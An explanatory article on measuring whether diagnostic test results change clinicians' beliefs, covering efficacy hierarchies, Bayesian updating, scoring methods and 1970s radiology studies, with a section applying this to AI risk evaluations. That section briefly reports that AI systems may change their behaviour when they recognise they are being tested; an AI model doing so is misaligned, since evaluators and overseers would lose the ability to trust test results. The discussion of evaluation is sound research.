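# Measuring whether test results change decision-makers' beliefs

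## What it means for a test to change a belief

Since the 1970s medical researchers have tried to measure how much doctors learn from a test by asking them how probable a diagnosis is before the result arrives and again afterwards. The difference can be small even when the test is accurate. For example, more than 90% of men whose chest pain comes on with exertion, in the pattern doctors call typical angina, have coronary artery disease, according to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, an Institute of Medicine primer. A doctor seeing such a man therefore starts at about 90%. The man then exercises while electrodes record his heart. An abnormal tracing raises the probability of disease to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. With either result the doctor still thinks the man has heart disease and still treats him, because most doctors would begin medical treatment at a probability well below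 76%.

The same test can change the probability of disease more when the diagnosis is less certain. A man with atypical angina, whose pain follows exertion less predictably, has about a two-in-three chance of disease. An abnormal tracing raises that to about 90%, and a normal one, by the primer's accuracy figures, lowers it to about 41%. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a 40-year-old woman with nonspecific chest pain and no cardiac risk factors. Even after an abnormal exercise test, she remains unlikely to have coronary disease because it was so improbable before the test.

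### Six levels of efficacy

Diagnostic-thinking efficacy is the degree to which a test result changes what the clinician believes about the diagnosis. It is the third of six levels in a hierarchy that Fryback and Thornbury set out in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991), building on X-ray studies of the 1970s. In order, the levels are the technical quality of the image, its diagnostic accuracy, change in the referring physician's thinking, change in the plan for managing the patient, the effect on the patient's health, and the costs and benefits to society.

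Fryback and Thornbury held that efficacy at each level is logically necessary, but not sufficient, for efficacy at the levels above it. For level 3, the reasoning seems to be that a scan helps a patient only if it leads a doctor to act differently, and a doctor whose beliefs haven't changed has no new reason to do so.

A test can change a doctor's mind without helping the patient. *Rationale for Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, a companion chapter to the primer, cites randomised trials of emergency endoscopy, in which doctors pass a camera into the gut of a patient with internal bleeding. The procedure gave doctors more diagnostic information but did not change how often they operated, how long patients stayed in hospital or how many died. The chapter also describes magnetic resonance imaging in multiple sclerosis, which showed damage in the brain better than any other method. No effective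 treatment existed at the time, so a neurologist could learn a great deal from the scan and still have nothing different to prescribe.

Payers, including the US Medicare and Medicaid agency, still consult the hierarchy. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 review of tests for infectious disease, reports that manufacturers' trials before launch mostly produce evidence at levels 1 and 2, which may not persuade insurers to pay for the tests.

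In *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests*, Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt (2009) compared 19 schemes of this kind. They found them useful for sorting studies into types but rejected the idea that researchers must complete the levels in order. A trial can measure patients' health directly without asking doctors what they believe. They added that studies of belief are studies of clinicians, who may be wrong to ignore a result or may confidently revise their beliefs without benefiting the patient.

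This objection does not affect most of the 1991 claim, because Fryback and Thornbury were describing a chain of causes and did not propose a timetable for research. Still, their claim about causes seems to need a qualification. Where a protocol ties treatment to the test result, a doctor can follow the protocol and help the patient without changing their own belief.

### How far a result should move a belief

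The percentages in the angina case come from a short calculation that uses the following terms. The pre-test probability is the probability a person gives to a condition before seeing the test result, and the post-test probability is the one they give afterward. The odds of a condition are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and odds of 2 correspond to a probability of two thirds.

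A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. To measure either, researchers have to know who has the condition, so they usually give the same patients a "gold standard", a second test reliable enough to establish the diagnosis. For the exercise test, the gold standard is coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries.

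The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the condition is present divided by the probability of the same result if it is absent. For a positive result, this equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), and for a negative result, (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the condition, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

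Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, connects these quantities. In its odds form it reads:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a doctor puts the probability of a disease at 30% and orders a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. Multiplying the pre-test odds of 0.43 by 4.5 gives odds of 1.93, which is a probability of 66%. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is 0.10/0.80 = 0.125, which brings the odds down to 0.054 and the probability to 5%.

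Many readers will find it easier to count people, which gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 patients like this one, 300 have the disease and 700 do not.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 270 | 140 | 410 |
| Negative result | 30 | 560 | 590 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 410 people with a positive result, 270 (66%) have the disease. Of the 590 with a negative result, 30 (5%) have it. The table also shows why the odds form works. Before the test, the ratio of people with the disease to people without it is 300 to 700. The test is positive for 90% of those with the disease and 20% of those without it, so a positive result multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.20.

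The same likelihood ratio changes the probability by very different amounts, depending on the doctor's starting estimate. A positive result on this test adds 36 percentage points for the patient at 30%, fewer than 8 for a patient at 90%, and about 3 for a patient at 1%.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same for all patients. The primer warns that they may not be, because a test can miss more disease at an early stage, which is also when the pre-test probability is low. The calculation also requires a pre-test probability, which the primer calls "largely guesswork". According to AHRQ, clinicians generally overestimate the chance of disease both before and after testing.

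The post-test probability a doctor gives can differ from the one calculated from the pre-test probability and the test's accuracy. Anyone who starts at 30% and accepts the two accuracy figures should arrive at 66%, but a real doctor with the same starting point may say 50% or 95%. Diagnostic-thinking efficacy concerns the number the doctor gives, and a study can measure it without assessing whether that number is right.

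### When a shift changes the decision

An action threshold is the probability at which a decision-maker would switch from one course of action to another. For a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, the threshold depends on B, the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H, the harm of treating someone who does not. If the probability of disease is p, treatment has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. These are equal at the threshold, where p = H/(B + H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, and treatment is worthwhile above it.

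Thresholds that low do occur. The definitive test for a blood clot in the lung uses a contrast agent to which some patients are allergic. The primer reports that many physicians would start anti-clotting drugs for such a patient when the probability of a clot is only 5 to 10%.

Go back to the patient at 30%, and suppose the treatment is a hazardous operation that the doctor would recommend only above 70%. A positive result lifts the probability to 66%. The doctor's opinion has changed a great deal, from "probably not" to "probably", and there is still no operation. Then a minor finding turns up with a likelihood ratio of just 1.4. It moves the probability from 66% to 73%, and the doctor operates. A shift of 7 points has reversed a decision that a shift of 36 points left alone. (The sum assumes that the minor finding is as informative in people who tested positive as in everyone else. The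 primer notes that researchers seldom check this assumption.)

If the treatment were instead a mild drug with a threshold of 20%, the doctor would already be treating at 30%. Raising the probability to 66% would not change that decision, so only a negative result would affect what the doctor did.

Pauker and Kassirer turned this into a rule for ordering tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two threshold probabilities of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two. For the operation and a harmless test with the accuracy given above, this range is about 34% to 95%, and any risks from the test would narrow it. The patient at 30% falls just below the range, so a doctor who followed the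 rule would not order the test, although a positive result would more than double the estimated probability of disease.

That verdict is right if the test is the last evidence the doctor will get, but in the example a minor finding came later. On its own, that finding would have moved the patient from 30% to less than 38%, well below the threshold for an operation. It changed the decision only because the earlier positive result had already brought the probability close to the threshold. A change of belief that doesn't alter the current plan can still affect a later one, and a study that records only changes of plan will miss it.

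### Evaluations of AI systems

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. In one kind of cybersecurity evaluation, the tester gives a model code containing a security flaw, and the model succeeds if it exploits the flaw to recover a hidden piece of information. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise test designers to settle first who will use the result and which decision depends on it. Their examples are a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy and a policymaker deciding whether it needs stricter access controls.

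The developer or regulator is in the same position as a clinician in medicine. They hold some view of how dangerous the system is, read the result, and may or may not revise that view. A forecaster, someone who states probabilities for future events, can also revise a belief after reading the result (level 3), but usually has no decision to make about the system (level 4).

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three ways an AI evaluation can fail to matter: testers may not detect a capability, people may misunderstand its significance, or other priorities may override accurate results. In terms of Fryback and Thornbury's medical levels, these are failures of accuracy, thinking and management, respectively.

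The counterpart to an action threshold is a risk threshold, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as a limit between acceptable and unacceptable risk that triggers specific actions when a system exceeds it. Gekker and colleagues would rely mainly on capability thresholds, which concern what the model can do, and want experts to agree on them before testing starts to avoid arguments at the end. As with a treatment protocol in a hospital, a score that automatically triggers a safeguard changes what the developer does whether or not it changes what anyone at the company thinks.

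Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It is hard to tell from this whether the companies' beliefs changed along with their actions, because being unable to rule out a risk is compatible with an estimate of that risk that rose sharply or one that stayed the same.

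Two differences from medicine limit the comparison. A hospital has many patients, and the 90% sensitivity in the worked example comes from counting them. A developer has one new system, and usually has no set of earlier systems, some known to be dangerous and some known to be safe, on which to try the evaluation. People then have to estimate the likelihood ratio of a result by judgement, so two people can read the same score and change their beliefs by different amounts without either making an arithmetic mistake.

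Counts from older models might not carry over to newer ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems that may change their behaviour when they recognise they are being tested. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats evaluations as partial evidence and concludes that no single benchmark can determine whether a model crosses an intolerable risk threshold.

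The other difference is that the outcome often never becomes known. A cardiologist who doubts an exercise test can send the patient for angiography, but there is no equivalent for checking the claim that a model would help someone build a weapon. If the developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may have been harmless without them. Medical treatment also hides what would have happened without it, but a gold-standard test can often settle the diagnosis anyway. Without such a test, researchers have little hope of checking calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a regulator raised an estimate from 5% to 15% after reading an evaluation, researchers could record the change but would have no way to find out which figure was closer to the truth.

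## How a change of belief is scored

A regulator who raises an estimate from 5% to 15% and a colleague who raises one from 45% to 55% both move by 10 percentage points, but the regulator's odds rise by a factor of 3.4 and the colleague's by a factor of 1.5. Researchers have to choose whether to record the change in percentage points, in odds, or in some other measure, and each option has a drawback.

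We can compare them using the worked example of the patient at 30%. A coherent doctor, meaning one whose probabilities obey Bayes' rule, will move to 66% after a positive result, which 410 patients in 1,000 get, and to 5% after a negative result, which the other 590 get.

### Percentage points and odds

The simplest score is a subtraction:

change = post-test probability − pre-test probability

Doctors can read a change in percentage points at a glance, but a point does not represent the same amount of evidence everywhere on the scale. A likelihood ratio of 4.5 adds 36 points to a starting probability of 30%, but fewer than 8 to one of 90%. *Comparative Clinical Efficacy of Computed Tomography, Ultrasonography, and Nuclear Medicine* (Boyle, 1983) lists this "scaling effect" first among the problems with percentages.

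The difference also has a sign, so rises and falls cancel when researchers average over patients. To avoid this, some researchers average the absolute difference. *Phase IV noninferiority controlled randomized trial*, which compared two tests for a shortage of the enzyme that digests milk sugar, used this average to measure impact on diagnostic thinking. Doctors' ratings changed by an average of 32 points with the newer test and 24 with the standard breath test. However, random changes in a doctor's ratings no longer cancel either. A doctor who says 30% on one occasion and 36% on the next, having learned nothing in between, adds 6 points to the total.

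The alternative is to work in odds. The implied likelihood ratio is a person's post-test odds divided by their pre-test odds, and it shows how strong they took the result to be. A doctor who goes from 30% to 66% has an implied ratio of 1.93/0.43 = 4.5. Researchers usually take its logarithm:

log implied likelihood ratio = log(post-test odds) − log(pre-test odds)

On the log-odds scale, a result that multiplies the odds by 4.5 scores +1.50 (using natural logarithms) and one that divides them by 4.5 scores −1.50, whatever the starting probability. The scores of successive results can be added together.

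The log odds ratio causes problems at the ends of the scale. Odds are zero at 0% and infinite at 100%, so a doctor who gives either answer has an infinite score. Doctors in the X-ray studies of the 1970s did give such answers, and most of them avoided odds when they had a choice. Even below 100%, a move from 95% to 99% implies an odds ratio of 5.2, which is more than the ratio for a move from 30% to 66%. Boyle pointed out that nobody had shown that clinicians are in different states of mind when they write 95%, 98% and 100%. If they aren't, much of an average log odds ratio could come from rounding.

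Boyle preferred to ask doctors for a range of probability instead of a single figure. Ranges suit the way doctors think, but they are a coarse measure because a real shift within one range scores zero, while even a trivial shift scores a full step if it crosses a boundary.

### Why the average shift should be zero

The coherent doctor's signed difference averages zero over the 1,000 patients. The doctor's belief rises by 35.9 points for 410 patients and falls by 24.9 points for the other 590, so the rises and the falls each total about 14,700 points and cancel out.

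This happens with any test. The average post-test probability of a coherent person equals the pre-test probability:

pre-test probability = (chance of a positive × probability after a positive) + (chance of a negative × probability after a negative)

In the example, this follows from counting patients. Of the 300 who have the disease, 270 test positive and 30 test negative, and sorting them into two groups doesn't change the total. It also follows without arithmetic, because a doctor who expected the result to raise the probability on average would already have grounds for a higher figure and should have given it before the test. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale.

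A mean signed shift near zero is not evidence against a test. If a perfect test raised the doctor's estimate by 70 points for 300 patients and lowered it by 30 points for 700, the mean shift would be zero, as it would be for a worthless test. A mean well away from zero over many patients suggests that either the doctor's starting estimates did not suit these patients or the doctor misread the results.

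The average change in belief can also be zero because errors cancel. Suppose a doctor always becomes surer of whatever they already thought, so that high probabilities rise and low ones fall. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for this pattern by plotting the change in belief against the starting belief for many questions and fitting a straight line. For a coherent reasoner, the slope is zero. A positive slope means that beliefs move further in the direction they already leaned.

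He and colleagues applied the check to language models. A second model rated how strongly each model's reasoning favoured an answer at the start and at the end. Positive slopes were widespread in questions about future events, disputes about values and decisions on academic papers. Where the right answer was available, steeper slopes were associated with less accurate final answers. The method is attractive because computing the slope doesn't require the right answer.

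### Uncertainty before and after the result

A good test should leave the doctor less uncertain, at least on average. One measure of uncertainty is entropy, which comes from the mathematics of communication. For a disease with probability p it is

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when the doctor is certain either way and 1 bit at 50%. With more than two possible diagnoses, the formula has one such term for each.

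Willis (2026), in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, defines the information gained from a finding as the fall in entropy. In Willis's example, a general practitioner thinks four diagnoses are equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits. Then the patient mentions that the pain comes on with exertion. One diagnosis rises to 70%, the other three fall to 10% each, and entropy falls to 1.36 bits, a gain of 0.64 bits.

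The fault appears when a result contradicts what the doctor expected. For the patient at 30%, entropy starts at 0.88 bits. A positive result raises the probability to 66%, which is closer to an even bet, so entropy rises to 0.93 bits. By this definition, the doctor has lost information by learning that the patient probably has the disease. Willis also remarks that a test that moves a diagnosis from 10% to 70% carries far more information than one that moves it from 10% to 13%. That seems plainly right, but if the only question is whether the patient has the disease, the larger move scores worse because it raises entropy more, from 0.47 to 0.88 bits.

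Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, shows how to avoid this. Benish imagines four diseases with probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, and a result that changes them to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The same four numbers are there in a different order, so entropy stays at 1.75 bits, although the leading diagnosis is now a different disease. A related quantity, relative entropy, does register the change:

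relative entropy = sum over diagnoses of post-test probability × log₂(post-test probability / pre-test probability)

Here it comes to 0.625 bits. Relative entropy is never negative, and for the positive result in the 30% example it is 0.39 bits. Relative entropy and the fall in entropy differ for single results, but their averages over both results are exactly equal, at 0.33 bits.

### Movement and uncertainty reduction

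The same agreement holds for simpler quantities. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) measure movement as the square of the change in probability and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0 at certainty and 0.25 at 50%. They prove that a coherent person's expected movement equals their expected reduction in uncertainty. This equality holds in the 30% example, where uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210.

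| Result | Share of patients | Post-test probability | Squared movement | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41% | 66% | 0.129 | −0.015 |
| Negative | 59% | 5% | 0.062 | 0.162 |
| Average | | 30% | 0.089 | 0.089 |

The proof takes one line of algebra. If p is the pre-test probability and q the post-test probability, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

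Since a coherent person's q averages out at p, the right-hand side averages zero.

The equality also holds over a series of results. In the 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who watches two coin tosses and states the probability that both are heads. The stated probability starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50%, then goes to 100% or 0% after the second. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0% and stays there. Total squared movement is 5/16 if the first toss is heads and 1/16 if it is tails. The average is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

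Changes in belief are squared because the sum of the squares has a fixed value for a coherent person, and the sum of absolute changes doesn't. A belief that drifts in thousands of tiny steps can cover any total distance, but the squares of those steps are almost zero.

A doctor who also starts at 30% might instead say 95% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one. The average post-test probability is then 0.41 × 95% + 0.59 × 5% = 42%, although only 30% of the patients have the disease. Average movement is 0.210, but uncertainty falls by only 0.163, so the doctor's beliefs move 29% more than the fall in uncertainty warrants. By the same measure, Augenblick and Rabin found an excess of about 20% among forecasters of world events.

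The check can't detect a faulty change of belief that starts from a probability of 50%, because the factor (2p − 1) is then zero and the two sides are equal whatever the new probability is. For example, a doctor who went from 50% to 75% after every result, good or bad, would pass.

Careless answers also distort the score, because random scatter in stated probabilities counts as movement. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) work through this effect in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, a study of language models choosing chemistry experiments. Scatter with variance σ² adds 2σ² to expected movement and leaves the expected fall in uncertainty unchanged. If a doctor's stated probabilities scatter with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that adds 0.02 to the 0.089 in the example, and a coherent doctor appears to move 22% too much.

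Akke and colleagues use successive changes in belief to estimate the scatter in the readings. If one reading is too high by chance, the next is likely to be lower, so noise tends to make neighbouring changes go in opposite directions. In 300 simulated runs of a rational agent, the correction reduced the excess from 0.024 to nearly zero. It needs at least three readings, but a before-and-after study usually has two. Researchers could get the third by asking doctors twice before the test result arrives.

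Augenblick and Rabin are less inclined to remove large random errors, which they regard as a departure from rationality worth detecting. Both positions seem reasonable for different purposes, since someone judging the doctor may want to keep these errors, while someone judging the test should remove them.

### Telling one mistake from another

Excess movement shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the problem. When researchers have measured a test's accuracy, they can compare the likelihood ratio implied by a change of belief with the ratio that the accuracy supports. In the example, the supported ratio is 4.5 for a positive result and 0.125 for a negative one.

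| Doctor | Before | After a positive | After a negative | Implied ratio, positive | Implied ratio, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 30% | 66% | 5% | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Over-reacts to positives | 30% | 95% | 5% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Under-reacts | 30% | 48% | 13% | 2.2 | 0.35 |
| Forgets the starting estimate | 30% | 82% | 11% | 10.5 | 0.29 |
| Starts too high | 60% | 87% | 16% | 4.5 | 0.125 |

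The doctor who says 95% and 5% interpreted negative results almost perfectly but took positive results to be about ten times as strong as they are. The under-reacting doctor's ratios are both too close to 1.

A doctor who forgets the starting estimate interprets the result as if the disease had been 50% likely before the test, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. Both implied likelihood ratios are then too high by the same factor, so positive results look like stronger evidence than they are, and negative results look like weaker evidence.

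The doctor in the last row updates correctly on the result but starts from an estimate of 60%, when 30% of the patients have the disease. Movement still exceeds the fall in uncertainty (0.145 against 0.115), so Augenblick and Rabin's check alone would not distinguish this doctor from one who over-reacts to the result. A wrong starting estimate and a wrong response to the result can also cancel out. Someone who starts at 60% and says 66% after a positive result reaches the right figure, but with an implied ratio of only 1.3.

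Averaging implied ratios over different tests can also hide errors. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, report that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. These errors might offset each other and leave the mean close to the supported value.

The supported ratio is an average over all positive results. A doctor who has looked at the scan may know that this positive is unusually clear, and may be right to go beyond 4.5. For most AI evaluations, nobody has measured a ratio, so only the checks that don't need one can be used.

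### Confidence in the leading diagnosis

Many studies ask for diagnostic confidence, meaning how sure clinicians are of their leading diagnosis. The averaging property doesn't apply to it, because the leading diagnosis can change. Before the test, the coherent doctor gives the patient a 30% chance of disease, so the leading diagnosis is "no disease", with 70% confidence. Afterwards it is either "disease" at 66% or "no disease" at 95%, and average confidence is 83%. The rise is justified, because the leading diagnosis is now right for 830 patients in 1,000 instead of 700.

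The over-reacting doctor is 95% confident after every result, a rise of 25 points, but is right for the same 830 patients. Scoring the test by the simple difference in confidence makes it look nearly twice as useful when this doctor uses it.

Ng and Palmer (2008), in *Assessing Diagnostic Confidence*, compared five ways of scoring changes of belief. In one of their cases, a doctor correctly suspects appendicitis with 70% confidence. After seeing a CT scan, the doctor switches to a wrong diagnosis, renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), with 90% confidence.

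- The basic method subtracts one confidence from the other and gives +20.
- The "retained diagnoses" method leaves the patient out, because the diagnosis changed.
- Omary's method takes the 30% left over from the first diagnosis as the starting confidence in the new one, and gives 90 − 30 = +60.
- The method that Tsushima, Aoki and Endo published in 2003 counts confidence as positive if the diagnosis is right and negative if it is wrong. It gives −90 − 70 = −160.
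- A score-based method, in which the size of the penalty depends on how serious the misdiagnosis is, gives −3.83 on a scale from −4 to +4.

Tsushima's method handles this case well, but it treats all wrong diagnoses the same. In another of Ng and Palmer's cases, the patient again has appendicitis, and the doctor goes from diagnosing renal colic with 70% confidence to diagnosing an ovarian cyst with 50% confidence. Tsushima's score is −50 − (−70) = +20, because the doctor is now less sure of a wrong answer. The score-based method gives −2.83, because the doctor is still missing a dangerous condition.

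Another problem with Tsushima's method is that doctors can raise their expected score by exaggerating their confidence whenever a diagnosis is more likely right than wrong. In the 30% example, the coherent doctor gains 31 points on average, the over-reacting doctor gains 35, and someone who claimed 100% confidence every time would gain 38.

The choice of method does not always affect the conclusion. Ng and Palmer applied all five methods to 62 patients with acute abdominal pain, and the results favoured CT each time. But the choice did matter in a trial described in an earlier conference abstract, *Assessing Diagnostic Confidence* (Ng, 2003). When patients were compared by randomly assigned group, the simple difference in confidence showed a significant benefit from early CT (p = 0.044), but a score that accounted for correctness did not (p = 0.82).

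### Crossing a threshold

Researchers who care about decisions can measure the share of cases in which the probability crosses a threshold for action. This score depends on the threshold chosen. The coherent doctor's probability never crosses the 70% required for the hazardous operation, so the score is zero. Every negative result moves it across the 20% required for the mild drug, so the score for the drug is 59%.

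Crossing the threshold can leave patients worse off. The over-reacting doctor crosses the 70% line after every positive result, and so would operate on 410 patients, of whom 270 have the disease and 140 do not. A threshold of 70% means that an unnecessary operation does 7 units of harm for every 3 units of benefit from a necessary one. The benefits come to 270 × 3 = 810 and the harms to 140 × 7 = 980, so these patients would have been better off overall if nobody had ordered the test.

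A measure that avoids this defines uncertainty as the payoff a decision-maker expects to lose by not knowing the truth. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) credits this measure to Frankel and Kamenica.

### Scoring against the truth

Once the true diagnosis is known, researchers can check whether the doctor's belief moved closer to it. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. If the doctor states 30% for every patient, the average score over the 1,000 patients is 0.210. The coherent doctor lowers it to 0.121, an improvement of 0.089. This equals the fall in p(1 − p), because a well-calibrated person's expected Brier score is p(1 − p).

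The over-reacting doctor improves by only 0.055. The under-reacting doctor, who says 48% and 13%, moves far less but improves by 0.073 and ends up closer to the truth.

With the logarithmic score, the improvement is log₂ of the ratio of the true state's post-test probability to its pre-test probability. This score penalizes confident errors more heavily, and the penalty is infinite if a doctor gives 0% to something that turns out to be true.

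Either score can be misleading for a single patient. Benish describes a person whose probability of cancer rises from 5% to 30% after a screening test, then falls to 1% after a more definitive one. If 1% is taken as the best available estimate, the screening test contributed −0.41 bits and the second test +0.45. Yet the screening test had worked properly, by placing this person in a group of whom 30% have cancer. Only its average score over many patients is a fair measure of the test.

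A change in score also depends on how bad the starting estimate was. The doctor who began at 60% improves by 0.154, far more than the coherent doctor, but still finishes with a worse score (0.146 against 0.121). Researchers therefore need to report the final score along with the improvement.

The table below gives each measure's average over the 1,000 patients for three doctors who all start at 30%. The coherent doctor scores best only on the last two measures.

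| Measure | Under-reacting (48% or 13%) | Coherent (66% or 5%) | Over-reacting (95% or 5%) | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed difference, points | −3 | 0 | +12 | Neither movement nor truth; it should be near 0 |
| Absolute difference, points | 17 | 29 | 41 | Movement |
| Squared movement | 0.030 | 0.089 | 0.210 | Movement |
| Size of log implied likelihood ratio | 0.94 | 1.84 | 2.79 | Movement |
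| Fall in entropy, bits | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.59 | Certainty, right or wrong |
| Rise in diagnostic confidence, points | 3 | 13 | 25 | Certainty, right or wrong |
| Share crossing a 70% threshold | 0% | 0% | 41% | Movement across one line |
| Tsushima's method, points | 11 | 31 | 35 | Truth, but also exaggeration |
| Improvement in Brier score | 0.073 | 0.089 | 0.055 | Movement towards the truth |
| Improvement in logarithmic score, bits | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.09 | Movement towards the truth |

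## The X-ray studies of the 1970s

The first large attempt to score tests by changes in doctors' beliefs came from the American College of Radiology (ACR). In 1971 its Committee on Efficacy Studies began to investigate how much X-ray examinations help the doctors who order them. Thornbury, Edwards and Fryback developed and piloted the method at the University of Michigan between 1971 and 1973, according to *Efficacy of diagnostic X-ray examination* (1978), a letter in JAMA. The letter credits them with the ideas of dividing efficacy into levels and of measuring a test's effect on a doctor's opinion by asking the doctor for probabilities. Fryback and Thornbury later expanded the levels into the six in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*.

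### Kidney X-rays at Michigan

In 1975 the Michigan researchers published results for the excretory urogram, an X-ray examination of the urinary tract. The doctor injects a contrast agent into the blood, the kidneys pass it into the urine, and films taken over about the next 15 minutes show the outline of the organs. Doctors use it to look for obstructions and for disease of the kidney's blood vessels, which causes about one in ten cases of high blood pressure. *Four Common X-Ray Procedures* (Wagner and Krieger, 1982), which also summarises the Michigan study, reports that in a series of almost 33,000 patients, 1.72% had an acute reaction to the procedure and one patient died.

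The study covered 67 patients at two outpatient clinics. Before the urogram, the referring doctor named the most likely diagnosis and gave its probability. After seeing the result, the doctor gave a new probability, and the researchers calculated the log implied likelihood ratio from the two probabilities. They used its absolute value as an index, so a diagnosis that became much less likely counted as much as one that became much more likely.

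The index was below 0.5 for 35 of the 67 patients (52%), which Wagner and Krieger describe as little or no change. Boyle, who reviewed these studies in 1983, reports that the researchers used natural logarithms. If so, an index of 0.5 means that the odds rose or fell by a factor of 1.65, as when a doctor's probability estimate rises from 50% to 62%.

About half of the patients whose doctors recorded no change had essential hypertension (high blood pressure not caused by another disease). Thornbury and colleagues inferred that the doctors had ordered these urograms to screen for disease of the kidney's blood vessels. If so, the doctors probably got the normal result they expected.

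### The national study

The ACR's main study ran from 1974 to 1977 and covered chest X-rays, urograms and other examinations in hospital emergency rooms.

1. Before the examination, the doctor who ordered it estimated the probability of two things: the most likely condition and the most significant disease. Doctors could answer in percentages or in odds, and the researchers had trained them extensively to use odds.
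2. The patient had the X-ray, and the same doctor reviewed it.
3. The doctor estimated both probabilities again, after a reminder of the first answers.
4. The researchers converted any percentages to odds and calculated the same logarithmic index as at Michigan.

Suppose a man arrives with a cough and a fever. The doctor thinks pneumonia is the most likely condition, at 40%, and lung cancer the most significant, at 5%. The film shows a patch typical of pneumonia, and the doctor revises these to 90% and 1%. The odds of pneumonia have risen from 0.67 to 9, a ratio of 13.5, so the index is 2.60. The odds of cancer have fallen to about a fifth of their earlier value, so the index is 1.65.

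By this measure, about 90% of chest examinations changed doctors' probabilities enough for the researchers to infer that the examinations were highly informative. Urograms also scored better than they had at Michigan. Only 34% had an index below 0.75, so at most 34% scored below 0.5, at least 18 percentage points less than in the Michigan study. Wagner and Krieger suggest that the studies may have differed in design or in their patients. The patients seem a likely explanation, because the diagnosis is more uncertain for someone who comes to an emergency room with sudden pain than for a clinic patient being screened.

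The hospitals and doctors in the ACR study were not randomly chosen. Doctors who agree to fill in probability forms may be more thoughtful about tests than their colleagues, or more enthusiastic about X-rays, so the 90% figure may not apply to emergency rooms in general.

### How doctors answered the forms

The ACR study also produced extensive evidence about how doctors handle probabilities. Boyle took much of it from Loop and Lusted's *American College of Radiology Diagnostic Efficacy Studies* (1978).

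Despite their training, only 20 to 30% of the doctors chose to answer in odds. This did not harm the calculation, because the researchers could convert percentages to odds afterwards, but it made the results hard to explain to the profession. Bell, another radiologist whom Boyle cites, complained that talk of log likelihood ratios "tends to turn off clinicians' ears". Nine percent of the questionnaires were unusable, some because the doctor had trouble with the idea of assigning a probability at all. The published results therefore leave out some of the doctors least at ease with the method.

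Doctors gave simple values such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% for 98.8% of their probabilities. Loop and Lusted saw no reason why such rough figures should not work in practice. But rounding is a bigger problem than it looks with a logarithmic index, because moving from one round number to the next changes the score by very different amounts in different parts of the scale.

| Change in the doctor's answer | Percentage points | Odds multiplied by | Index |
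|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 4 | 5.2 | 1.65 |
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| 20% to 30% | 10 | 1.7 | 0.54 |
| 30% to 40% | 10 | 1.6 | 0.44 |
| 40% to 50% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.41 |

Wagner and Krieger apply a cut-off of 0.5 to the Michigan results. Under this cut-off, a doctor who goes from 40% to 50% counts as having learned little or nothing, while one who goes from 1% to 5% counts as having learned a lot. Near the ends of the scale, a doctor who uses round numbers passes the cut-off with even the smallest change they can report. A doctor whose belief changed by less than that would probably write the same number twice and score zero.

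In more than 13% of cases, the doctor's first estimate was already above 98% or below 2%. Bell concluded that doctors order X-rays to become more certain than they already are. Some doctors answered zero or 100%, despite strict instructions not to. Loop and Lusted thought these doctors almost always meant a very small or very large probability. That is plausible, but a researcher still doesn't know which small number to use in place of zero.

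The researchers could also compare some estimates with the facts. In 197 cases of injury to an arm or leg, the doctor had put the probability of a fracture at 50%. If these estimates had been well calibrated, about 98 of the patients would have had a fracture. Fewer than 36% did, which is at most 70 patients. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

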